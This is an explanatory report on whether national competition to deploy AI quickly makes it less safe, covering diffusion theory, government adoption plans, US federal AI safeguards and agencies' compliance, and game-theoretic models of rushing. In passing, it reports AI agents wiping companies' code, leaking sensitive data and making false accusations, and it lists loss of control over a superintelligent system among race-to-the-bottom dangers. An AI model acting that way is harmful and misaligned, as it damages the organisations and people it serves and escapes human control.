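# Adoption races: does national competition to deploy AI quickly make it less safe?

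## What is an adoption race, and how does it differ from a race to build better AI?

An adoption race is a competition in which states speed up their deployment of artificial intelligence because they fear that rivals will deploy it sooner or more widely. Deploying an AI system means putting it into real use, for example in a tax office, a hospital or an army brigade. Most public discussion of an "AI race" is about which country or company will train the most capable model first. The view that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing the best version of it has a smaller literature, which has grown quickly in the past few years. Governments that hold this view have a reason to compete over deployment.

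Writers on the subject often use "adoption" and "diffusion" interchangeably. In this report, adoption means that one organisation or person decides to use a technology and then uses it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology across all the firms, agencies and people who could use it. Diffusion is a race only where fear of a rival changes its pace. It can also be fast for other reasons. A firm may buy an AI system because it saves money, and a ministry may buy one because a supplier was persuasive.

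Such fear may have sped up the adoption of earlier technologies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that hasten adoption, because a country that lags becomes vulnerable to attack or coercion. Their claim is about speed and leaves open whether the states that hurried were also careless.

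### The diffusion argument

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is the main source of the view that using a technology matters more than inventing it. His argument begins with what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which raise productivity in many sectors after long adaptation. In the podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (The New Bazaar, 2024), Ding offers a rough test of how general a technology is. Advances in AI will change how firms make electric cars, while advances in electric cars do little for AI, so AI is the more general of the two. He also notes that patents citing machine-learning patents come from a wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology patents. He admits that forecasts about which technologies will become general-purpose can be wrong,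 as they were for nanotechnology twenty years ago.

Factory electrification is a clear example of this long adaptation. A steam-powered factory had one central engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, and productivity barely rose. The gains came when they gave each machine its own electric drive and changed the factory's layout. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a South China Morning Post interview, Ding says four decades passed between the first electric dynamo and the rise in American productivity.

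The argument is that a country's long-run power depends on sustained economic growth, and that the largest differences in growth between great powers come from general-purpose technologies. No country can keep such an invention to itself, since several have advanced firms and ideas cross borders. So on this view, the countries that gain most are those that spread the technology most widely, which depends mostly on how many people have ordinary working skill in it. Elite research also helps, but a country can use research done elsewhere.

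Ding's best case is the United States overtaking Britain between about 1870 and 1914. The technology was machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. America did not lead in inventing them. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding describes Britain, France and Germany as more sophisticated scientific powers that also had very sophisticated machine tools. But Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, and Germany trained many whose work was theoretical and remote from industry. The United States passed the Morrill Act, which created land-grant universities to teach the mechanical arts. Within a few decades, by Ding's count, the number of universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred. Private bodies such as the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia connected engineers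 across trades, and manufacturers agreed on common screw threads. As a result, according to Ding's *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), American manufacturing in 1907 had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German manufacturing.

When he applied the same reasoning to China, Ding found that it was better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that China's average world rank was 13.8 on innovation indicators and 47.2 on diffusion indicators, against 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. The rankings came from an index for 2020, before the current generation of AI products, and other analysts now assess China's position differently. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also treats diffusion as decisive, but suggests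 that China may already be years ahead at putting AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

Ding also limits his argument to economic growth, which people who borrow it tend to leave out. He told the senators that his testimony had "less bearing" on other channels by which AI affects national security, and that for prestige, control of supply chains and military power it may be right to put invention first. He added that an army that fields an advanced system first may still be slow to spread it through its branches. Even so, a defence ministry that cites the rise of American machine tools as a reason to hurry AI into combat units is applying the theory beyond what Ding claims it covers.

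Ding's theory also draws criticism in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of his book with his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which training institutions work, rather than infer this from the countries that succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not do this.

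David Kang disputes Ding's account of Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. Ding blames the weak diffusion of computers through the rest of the Japanese economy, while Kang thinks Japan was simply too small. Ding replies that Japan came close, with total output reaching 71 per cent of America's and output per head peaking at around 85 per cent. These figures show that Japan was a contender, but not that weak diffusion stopped it, and with only three industrial revolutions to study, the dispute is hard to settle. It seems sound to say that wide use of a technology matters a great deal, but less certain that it decides which great power comes out on top.

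### Five races, and where adoption fits

Ding contrasts two contests. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), his paper for the American think tank, sets an "AI diffusion marathon" against the sprint that many in Washington imagine, in which the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system at least as able as people across most tasks) wins outright. Other analysts divide the field more finely. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China:

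- to innovate, which in practice means to reach AGI
- to integrate AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies
- to integrate AI into the economy
- to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres, models and standards
- the "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, keeps the list and calls it a pentathlon.

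The adoption race covers two of these, military integration and economic integration. It overlaps with the contest to supply other countries, since a government that exports AI wants foreigners to adopt it, but that contest is mainly about whose products they use. The race to the bottom is not a contest anyone sets out to win, but a description of what may happen to safety inside the other four. Kahl and Mitre illustrate it mostly with dangers from more capable models: engineered pathogens, devastating cyberattacks, and loss of control over a superintelligent system. It could also include cutting corners when a country hurries ordinary systems into ordinary offices, but they don't address that in their list.

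More countries can enter an adoption race than a race to AGI. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and scarce chips, whereas a state can adopt a model that somebody else trained. *The Great AI Game*, an analysis by the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, observes that open models have repeatedly caught up with the leading ones within months, which gives second-tier states access to modern AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) identify adapting AI for government and the economy as the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead.

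Not everyone agrees that states are racing to adopt AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates AI methods, applications and adoption, and argues that each moves at its own speed. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, the essay finds that US–China competition has centred more on developing models than on deploying them. By contrast, an article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, says Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term diffusion than about AGI.

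### Patience or haste

People who accept the diffusion view draw opposite lessons from it. Ding argues for patience. If the contest lasts decades and has no obvious finish line, a few months spent on care make almost no difference, since six months of testing is little more than one per cent of forty years. He advised the Senate committee to "keep calm" and said that the claim that American regulation would let China race ahead does "not hold water". In 2023 he also said that Chinese language models trailed by years, but that reassurance is out of date, as Kahl and Mitre now put the gap at months. His argument about the length of the contest does not depend on that gap.

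*The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, a Biden-era essay by Schneider and Mittelsteadt, draws on the same history, cites Ding, and concludes that faster adoption is urgent. They write that diffusion is the bottleneck, so policy should help AI avoid the decades of delay that held back electricity. They ask regulators to begin with a light touch, oppose licences for AI, and warn that Western diffusion may fall behind if Beijing regulates more lightly. For safety, they want developers to disclose more about training data and intended uses, and they want public money for research on detecting AI output. They also favour a proposal under which the US Food and Drug Administration would approve the organisations that write medical software, rather than each product. That would let security fixes reach hospitals sooner, but it would also move much of the checking from the regulator to the company.

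The disagreement is about what takes up the forty years. If it is mostly red tape and timid managers, government pressure can shorten the delay and do little harm. If it is mostly the work of redesigning jobs, training people and finding out what the technology does badly, pressure will get AI installed everywhere with little gain, like an electric motor bolted into a steam factory. The history of factories supports the second explanation, and so does Ding's remark in the podcast that people will have to monitor AI systems as part of deploying them. If that explanation is right, some of the delay is safety work, and a government that cuts that work loses both the safety and the gain.

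Politicians may still hurry. Drezner points out that a payoff decades away is too distant to give even far-sighted policymakers an incentive to pursue it. A minister who accepts that diffusion matters still needs results before the next election, and the number of offices that have installed AI is easy to show. The diffusion view can therefore shift competitive pressure from a few laboratories to ministries, firms and armies, even though its best-known advocate uses it to argue for calm.

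### What haste could damage

Suppose a benefits office installs a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for housing support and which documents to send. Whether that is safe depends on three things.

Reliability is how consistently the chatbot gives the right answer in actual use. The chatbot should be as accurate for a widow with part-time wages and a foreign pension as for someone with a simple case, and its accuracy should not drop when the supplier updates the model.

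The most important kind of safety testing here is pre-deployment testing, which checks a system's accuracy, security and failure modes in its intended use before people depend on it. The office might run several hundred closed cases through the chatbot and compare its answers with caseworkers' decisions. It might also try to trick the chatbot into revealing another person's file.

Oversight is the authority and practical ability of people or institutions to check, correct and stop the system. Caseworkers need to see what the chatbot told a claimant and have time to read it. Someone needs the authority to turn the chatbot off, and a claimant who got a wrong answer needs a way to appeal.

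An office with a deadline can skimp on any of these without anyone noticing on launch day, because the chatbot greets people politely whether or not the staff tested it on the widow's case.

### The two kinds of race compared

| | Race to build better AI | Race to deploy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A handful of laboratories, and the governments that fund or restrain them | Thousands of ministries, firms and military units, sometimes on orders from above |
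| Who tests | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The organisation that installs the system, its supplier, or nobody |
| Who suffers harm | Potentially anyone, including people who never use the model | First the people whom the system serves or judges: claimants, patients, soldiers |
| How easily people can undo a mistake | A company can withdraw a model that it hosts; nobody can recall one whose parameters are public | An office can switch a system off, as long as it can still do the work without it |

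The row on testing matters most for the benefits office. A laboratory can measure how often its model makes errors in general, but it does not know one town's housing rules or how claimants there phrase their questions. Only the office can test for that, and it may have no one who knows how. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, give deployers and developers the primary responsibility for preventing accidents and add that how well they do so will depend on incentives. By the journal club's account, they contrast aviation and self-driving cars, where blame for harm is clear and the market can reward safety, with social media, where blame is not clear. A benefits office has weaker market incentives than any of these industries, because a claimant who gets bad answers cannot take her claim to a competitor.

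Deployment also tends to cause harm in small, separate incidents. Jackson collects recent reports of AI agents (systems that act on their own) wiping companies' code and leaking sensitive information, and of AI systems making false accusations against people. He cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. He is willing to see the less damaging incidents as a good sign, since organisations learn by experimenting and some experiments fail. But he worries about systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, where a fault spreads before anyone understands it.

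Adoption also becomes harder to reverse over time. In its first month the chatbot is easy to remove, because the caseworkers who used to answer the questions still work there. But the gains that Ding describes come from reorganising work around the new technology, which makes it hard to remove. Once the office has closed its telephone line and let the experienced staff go, a manager who discovers that the chatbot has been misadvising widows can still switch it off, but has no one left who can answer their questions.

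## Are governments competing to deploy AI fastest?

Politicians talk about races often, and the word alone proves little, because a government can invoke a foreign rival to sell a plan that it wanted anyway. Three tests help to tell an adoption race from an ordinary drive to modernise:

- Official documents name a rival as a reason to adopt AI quickly.
- The government sets its timetable by reference to that rival.
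- The government changes course after the rival moves.

Any government can pass the first test by putting a sentence in a foreword. The second is harder to pass because setting a date commits officials to something. The third gives the best evidence, as long as the government had not already planned the new policy before its rival acted.

### The United States

The Trump administration opens *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration wants the country to lead in applying AI as well as in building it. It says the bottleneck is slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and calls for a "try-first" culture across industry. It attributes the slow adoption partly to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, so by its own account missing safeguards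 are one of the things holding adoption back.

The plan closely fits the second test for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but not for civilian agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces a recommendation that officials compare how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI for national security, and then adjust American adoption programmes to the result. Civilian agencies must give frontier language models (the most capable ones available) to every employee whose work could benefit, as far as practicable, but the plan sets no deadline for this. The expected timetable for the whole plan is fast, but it does not depend on what China does. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin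 Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

Evidence for the third test is weak. The largest shift in American AI policy came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, so the election explains it better than anything China did. China set its own national adoption targets in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan, but Chinese leaders had announced the initiative behind them in March 2024.

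The government-wide purchasing deals fit the same pattern. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buyer, arranged for agencies to use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for one dollar per agency for a year, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. GSA presented the deals as a way to carry out the Action Plan, which links them indirectly to the race. The deals set prices but did not require agencies to reach any minimum level of use.

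### Britain, the European Union, South Korea and Abu Dhabi

Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, warns in its foreword that the country risks falling behind the United States and China. Clifford recommends that departments scan for promising tools for public services, pilot them quickly and scale up the ones that work. He sets no overall deadline or target share of services. He finished the plan before Trump took office and before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that alarmed Western governments that month, so it cannot be a response to either.

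British auditors had already found that departments would struggle to scale up AI. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reported that 37 per cent of the 87 public bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI, usually for only a few purposes. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) classed 28 per cent of central government's computer systems as outdated "legacy" technology. The government would have to deal with these systems before it could deploy AI faster than China, but 21 of the 72 riskiest had no funding for repairs. About half the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, and by January 2025 departments had published only 33 records in the register meant to tell the public where government uses algorithms.

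The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) directs about €1 billion to adoption and asks organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions and weigh its risks. The Commission worries about dependence on foreign technology, which is a kind of rivalry. But the main European target, that 75 per cent of firms should use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, comes from a programme that the EU adopted in 2022, so it was not a response to today's American or Chinese models.

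South Korea and Abu Dhabi compete for rank. In September 2024 the South Korean government said that it wanted to be one of the world's top three AI powers, with 70 per cent of industry and 95 per cent of the public sector using AI by 2030. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, announced in January 2025 that it would become the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. Abu Dhabi's plan comes closest of the civilian plans to passing the second test, because being first requires finishing before others. But this doesn't show that fear drives the plan, since a government can want a ranking for prestige, or to attract investors, without believing that it will suffer if a neighbour gets there sooner.

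| Government | Adoption target | Deadline | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (civilian) | Frontier models for every federal employee who could benefit | None | Minimum practices for "high-impact" uses |
| United Kingdom | Pilot AI tools and spread the successful ones through public services | None overall | A state institute that tests advanced models; a public register of algorithms |
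| European Union | 75 per cent of firms using cloud, big data or AI | 2030 | The AI Act, whose high-risk rules the EU has postponed |
| South Korea | 70 per cent of industry and 95 per cent of the public sector | 2030 | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
| Abu Dhabi | First AI-native government, with all processes automated | 2027 | Government systems on a cloud under national control |

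Rivalry is therefore plain in what governments write and hard to find in their civilian timetables. American defence and intelligence agencies are the exception.

### How M-25-21 treats "high-impact" AI

The main safeguard on civilian AI in the American government is a memorandum called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued it on 3 April 2025. In it, OMB tells agencies to adopt AI faster and lists what they must do before using it on people. OMB also mentions "global AI dominance" and asks agencies to buy American, but names no rival country. Most of the reasons it gives are domestic, such as better services and lower costs.

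The stricter rules apply only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, privacy, access to jobs and public services, health, safety and critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding whether someone keeps a benefit. A system is not exempt just because a person makes the final decision.

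For these uses an agency must carry out seven practices:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects how people will really use it. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model can send it questions and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results back.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the quality of the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
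3. Monitor the system afterwards, with periodic human review, to catch faults and changed conditions.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people whom a decision harms a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

This list is sensible and covers most of what a hurried office would be tempted to skip. Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026, after which they had to safely stop any high-impact use that did not comply. OMB was generous to give them sixteen months more than the Biden administration's memorandum, which it replaced. That memorandum had required minimum practices by 1 December 2024, with extensions on request, as the trade news site Biometric Update reported at the time.

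An agency also has several lawful ways around the list. It can determine that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact because the output is not a principal basis for anything the agency does. The official who decides this must document it and notify the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. For example, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, but an agency could argue that a chatbot advising people on housing support only gives information and that caseworkers still decide. That argument would be reasonable, but it would not help someone who never applies because the chatbot wrongly told them they did not qualify.

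Pilots are also exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to renew the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Some agencies have promised to limit waivers. The National Archives, for example, will grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

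The weakness is that OMB also makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI adoption. No outside body has to approve a waiver before it takes effect, and the minimum practices do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems.

### What agencies had reported by late 2026

Shortly after the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, from the federal technology news site FedScoop, describes compliance at some of them. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every compliance field for the 90 high-impact uses it had in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four other uses back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or dropped any use that did not meet the standard.

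Other answers were less reassuring. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither replied nor posted an update.

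FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The clearest was at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that it did not class as high-impact. Agencies more often reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot assistants at another laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may well be right, since a writing assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But because reclassifying a tool can also avoid the safeguards, counting waivers is a poor way to find out how often agencies avoid them.

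Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relabelled AI tools and deleted the safeguard entries for them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the department's July update, published about three months late, with the January entries. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard entries it had previously filled in. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although DHS said the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted that tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress", and disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. However, the department raised one airport-security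 tool to high-impact and retired a system that had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond.

The FBI was further behind. In January it had disclosed nine high-impact uses in operation and had not completed the required practices for any of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The Justice Department, the FBI's parent agency, then missed the April deadline. It still had no updated inventory when the FBI's chief AI officer told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses, compared with the 50 listed in January. She said a review board oversees testing of each use, but outsiders cannot check this.

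Common office software is even harder to track. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report widely used commercial AI in consolidated form because OMB considers it impractical to list each use. Homeland Security's consolidated list includes a document-review platform that Customs and Border Protection uses to answer public records requests. The platform can mark documents as relevant without a person deciding, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* notes that the list includes nothing about how the department manages the risk.

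The inventories establish that some agencies kept high-impact systems running after OMB's deadline to comply or stop using them, without publicly showing that they had complied. The inventories are weaker evidence of how well the systems were tested, because an office may have tested a system well and left the form blank, or filled in the form after a test that would not have caught many problems.

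Officials then loosened some of the rules. In August 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB's own list presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, so the advice must rest on the difference between supporting a decision and being a principal basis for it, which can be small in a busy hiring office.

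A Homeland Security directive in force since September goes further by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on uses such as relying solely on AI output to arrest someone or deny a benefit. The officer cannot override law, regulation or government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The minimum practices in M-25-21, which is government-wide policy, should therefore survive, but the department's own prohibitions have less protection. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that the officer can grant waivers without independent review, without telling Congress or the public, and for an indefinite period. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the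 Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal disclosure standards.

### Other reasons to hurry

None of these agencies has said that it skipped a test because of China. Officials who explain their haste usually talk about money and workload.

The most candid was Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes him as saying at a conference in October 2026 that his department no longer had the staff and contractors to keep a person checking AI systems as they work, so the tools would have to do the work and report back. He attributed this loss of oversight to budget cuts. He still wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, on networks that the department monitors continuously, and he wanted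 more national regulation of AI.

Workload also gives agencies a reason to adopt AI. Homeland Security began the 2025 fiscal year with 221,068 pending requests for public records, received more than a million, processed nearly as many, and ended with 245,572. It plans to add AI to the process. An office with that backlog would want automation even if no other country were using AI.

Governments themselves prefer to cite productivity as their reason for deploying AI, and this explanation has some merit. A State Department official told the October conference that he estimates the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average, though he gave no figure for time lost to correcting mistakes. The growth in use also began well before the Action Plan. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*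 (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Suppliers also push governments to adopt AI. A company that sells its product for a dollar in the first year presumably expects to earn more later, once staff rely on it. A low price also removes one of the few occasions when an agency has to ask whether it needs a tool. Without a discount, budgets can discourage adoption. The FBI's chief AI officer, for example, called current prices "a little steep".

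Imitation is the hardest explanation to separate from rivalry. Governments publish similar plans within months of one another and use similar language about leadership. They might be afraid of losing, or they might be copying what a modern government seems to do. The third test could separate the two, since a government that fears losing should speed up when a rival does, while an imitator might only publish a strategy. The civilian plans provide too few clear cases to show which explanation is right.

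Rivalry probably influences national leaders more than agency staff. It gives a president a reason to tell agencies to remove barriers, and it makes caution sound unpatriotic. Budget cuts and backlogs then determine where an agency relaxes its safeguards. If so, hiring more people would improve oversight at the Department of Agriculture more than a treaty with China would.

The calls in mid and late 2026 to slow the development of frontier models might have slowed adoption plans too, if leaders had come to see AI in general as too risky to rush. There is little sign of that in the United States. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports that on 2 October the federal government's technology fund announced $83 million in new investments at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation, some of it for AI agents. At the conference later that month, officials from several agencies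 described expanding their use of AI alongside efforts to govern it. These plans seem compatible with the calls, which concerned training more powerful models, because an agency can install last year's model while a laboratory pauses work on the next. But such a pause would not restore the staff who used to check the output at the Department of Agriculture.

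## When does rivalry make it rational to deploy before testing is done?

Even a government with no rival has a reason to deploy AI before it finishes testing, because testing delays the benefits. To see how a rival changes the decision, it helps to first work out how fast a country should adopt a risky technology without one.

### One country with nobody to race

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman build an economic model of this choice. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows beforehand whether the new technology will turn out to have widespread harmful uses, called a "disaster" in the paper. If a disaster happens, the sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that language models might be impossible to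 remove from secondary schools even after it became clear that they harmed learning. They also assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

In this model, time that passes without a disaster is good news. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) start with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster lies ahead and assume that, if it does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the 20 per cent falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and about 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch when:

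extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of getting stuck × cost of being stuck

Over time, the new technology's output advantage over the old one grows, and the yearly chance of disaster falls. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous sectors last.

The numerical example assumes that the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, that half of the sectors that have switched get stuck, and that the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, half should have switched only after about 35 years, and full adoption takes about 40.

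If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that the possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The other is that when the benefits far in the future are very large, a country loses little by delaying a few years at the start, compared with what it would lose in a disaster it can't undo. So under these assumptions, faster improvement in AI is a reason for a country to adopt it more slowly, even though a minister might cite it as a reason not to wait.

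The exact years deserve little weight. The 20 per cent, for instance, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. The more useful result is that adoption should start slowly and speed up as evidence of safety grows.

They also find that private firms adopt too fast, because firms count only the damage they would suffer themselves. Firms may even adopt in the wrong order, because a dangerous use can also be profitable. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. The best remedy in the model is a separate tax for each sector, but a government may not know enough to set it. It can still improve matters by keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The American rules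 for high-impact AI rest on similar reasoning, although they don't make agencies wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman's weakest assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. The economist Joshua Gans has replied that some harms are discovered only through use, so a country may learn nothing by waiting. According to the summary of his analysis in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), whether delay is best depends on how people learn about the harms and whether they can reverse them. Acemoglu and Lensman partly concede this, writing that early adoption may in practice help people learn or may increase the risks, and they suggest trying the technology in a few sectors first.

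The benefits office can learn about its housing chatbot in both ways. Running old cases through the chatbot will reveal many of its wrong answers, but not how many people give up on a claim after a confident wrong answer, because nobody in the old cases had spoken to a chatbot. The office has to watch real claimants to find that out. It could do so with a few hundred volunteers while keeping the telephone line open, so Gans's point supports a pilot more than a national launch.

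### Adding a rival

This example uses invented numbers to show how a rival changes the choice. Two states each have an AI system ready, and each can deploy it now or test it for a year. All amounts are in billions of dollars. The system brings each state 40 in later benefits. Deploying now brings an extra year of benefits, B, worth 10. If the system fails badly, the state loses L, worth 60. An untested system fails with probability 0.3 and a tested one with probability 0.1. A state that deploys a year before its rival also takes R, worth 5, from that rival, perhaps by winning export customers or a temporary military advantage.

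A state that tests can expect 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 34. A state that deploys at once can expect 40 + 10 − 0.3 × 60 = 32. Without a rival, then, either state would test. With a rival, the payoffs look like this:

| | The other state tests | The other state deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| **This state tests** | 34 each | 29 for this state, 37 for the other |
| **This state deploys now** | 37 for this state, 29 for the other | 32 each |

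If its rival tests, a state gets 37 by deploying now and 34 by testing. If its rival deploys now, the state gets 32 by deploying now and 29 by testing. Each state does better by deploying now whatever the other does, so both do and get 32, although both would have got 34 by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The loss of 2 each is small, but the expected number of failures across the two states triples, from 0.2 to 0.6.

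Rushing gains a state B, and it also gains R, either by taking it from the other state or by not losing it. The cost is the added risk of failure. A state therefore rushes when:

R > (0.3 − 0.1)L − B

Here the right-hand side is 12 − 10 = 2, and R is 5, so both states rush. If R were below 2, both would test. If B were 13, the right-hand side would be negative, and each state would rush even without a rival. So rivalry explains the rush only when a state would have tested without a rival.

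One state's promise to test does not help in this example, because the other still does better by rushing. Both would have to commit to testing, and each would need a way to check that the other was doing it. Faster testing could also help. If the states could do the same tests in six months, B would fall to 5 and the threshold would rise to 7, so an R of 5 would no longer justify rushing.

### How the answer changes

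The example depends heavily on R. If Ding is right that a general-purpose technology takes decades to pay off, a year's head start in the civilian economy should be worth very little. At R = 1, both states test. But states act on what they believe R is. If both believe it is 5 when it is really 1, both rush and get 32, although either would have got 33 by testing while the other rushed. They race because they overestimate R, and better information about what a head start is worth could end the race.

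The officials who decide may also not bear the whole loss, a point Acemoglu and Lensman make about firms. Suppose a third of the harm falls on benefit claimants who cannot make the government pay for it. The officials then count L as 40 instead of 60, so they value deploying now at 38 and testing at 36. They would rush even without a rival, and if there were one, an observer might blame the race. In this example, officials rush without a rival whenever they count less than 50 of the 60.

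*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) studies companies that race to build advanced AI while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each company bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, because some of the harm falls on its rivals. In the paper's illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from the common rule.

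Gan takes the 18 months and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario, so neither number is a finding. His model is also about building AI rather than deploying it. It applies best to deployments whose failures cross borders, such as a military system that starts a fight by mistake. A faulty benefits chatbot mostly hurts people in the country that installed it, so a government that listens to its people has a stronger reason to test it.

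A rival's accident can also make waiting more attractive. Suppose a state that waits sees what goes wrong with its rival's system and uses this to remove the last 0.1 chance of failure from its own. It then gets 40 − 5 = 35, which is better than the 32 from rushing alongside the rival, so one state rushes and the other waits. Waiting is still better if the lesson only brings the later state's chance of failure below 0.05. However, the state that waits has to find out about the accident, and its system has to be similar enough for the lesson to apply. Governments have reasons to hide failures, especially military ones.

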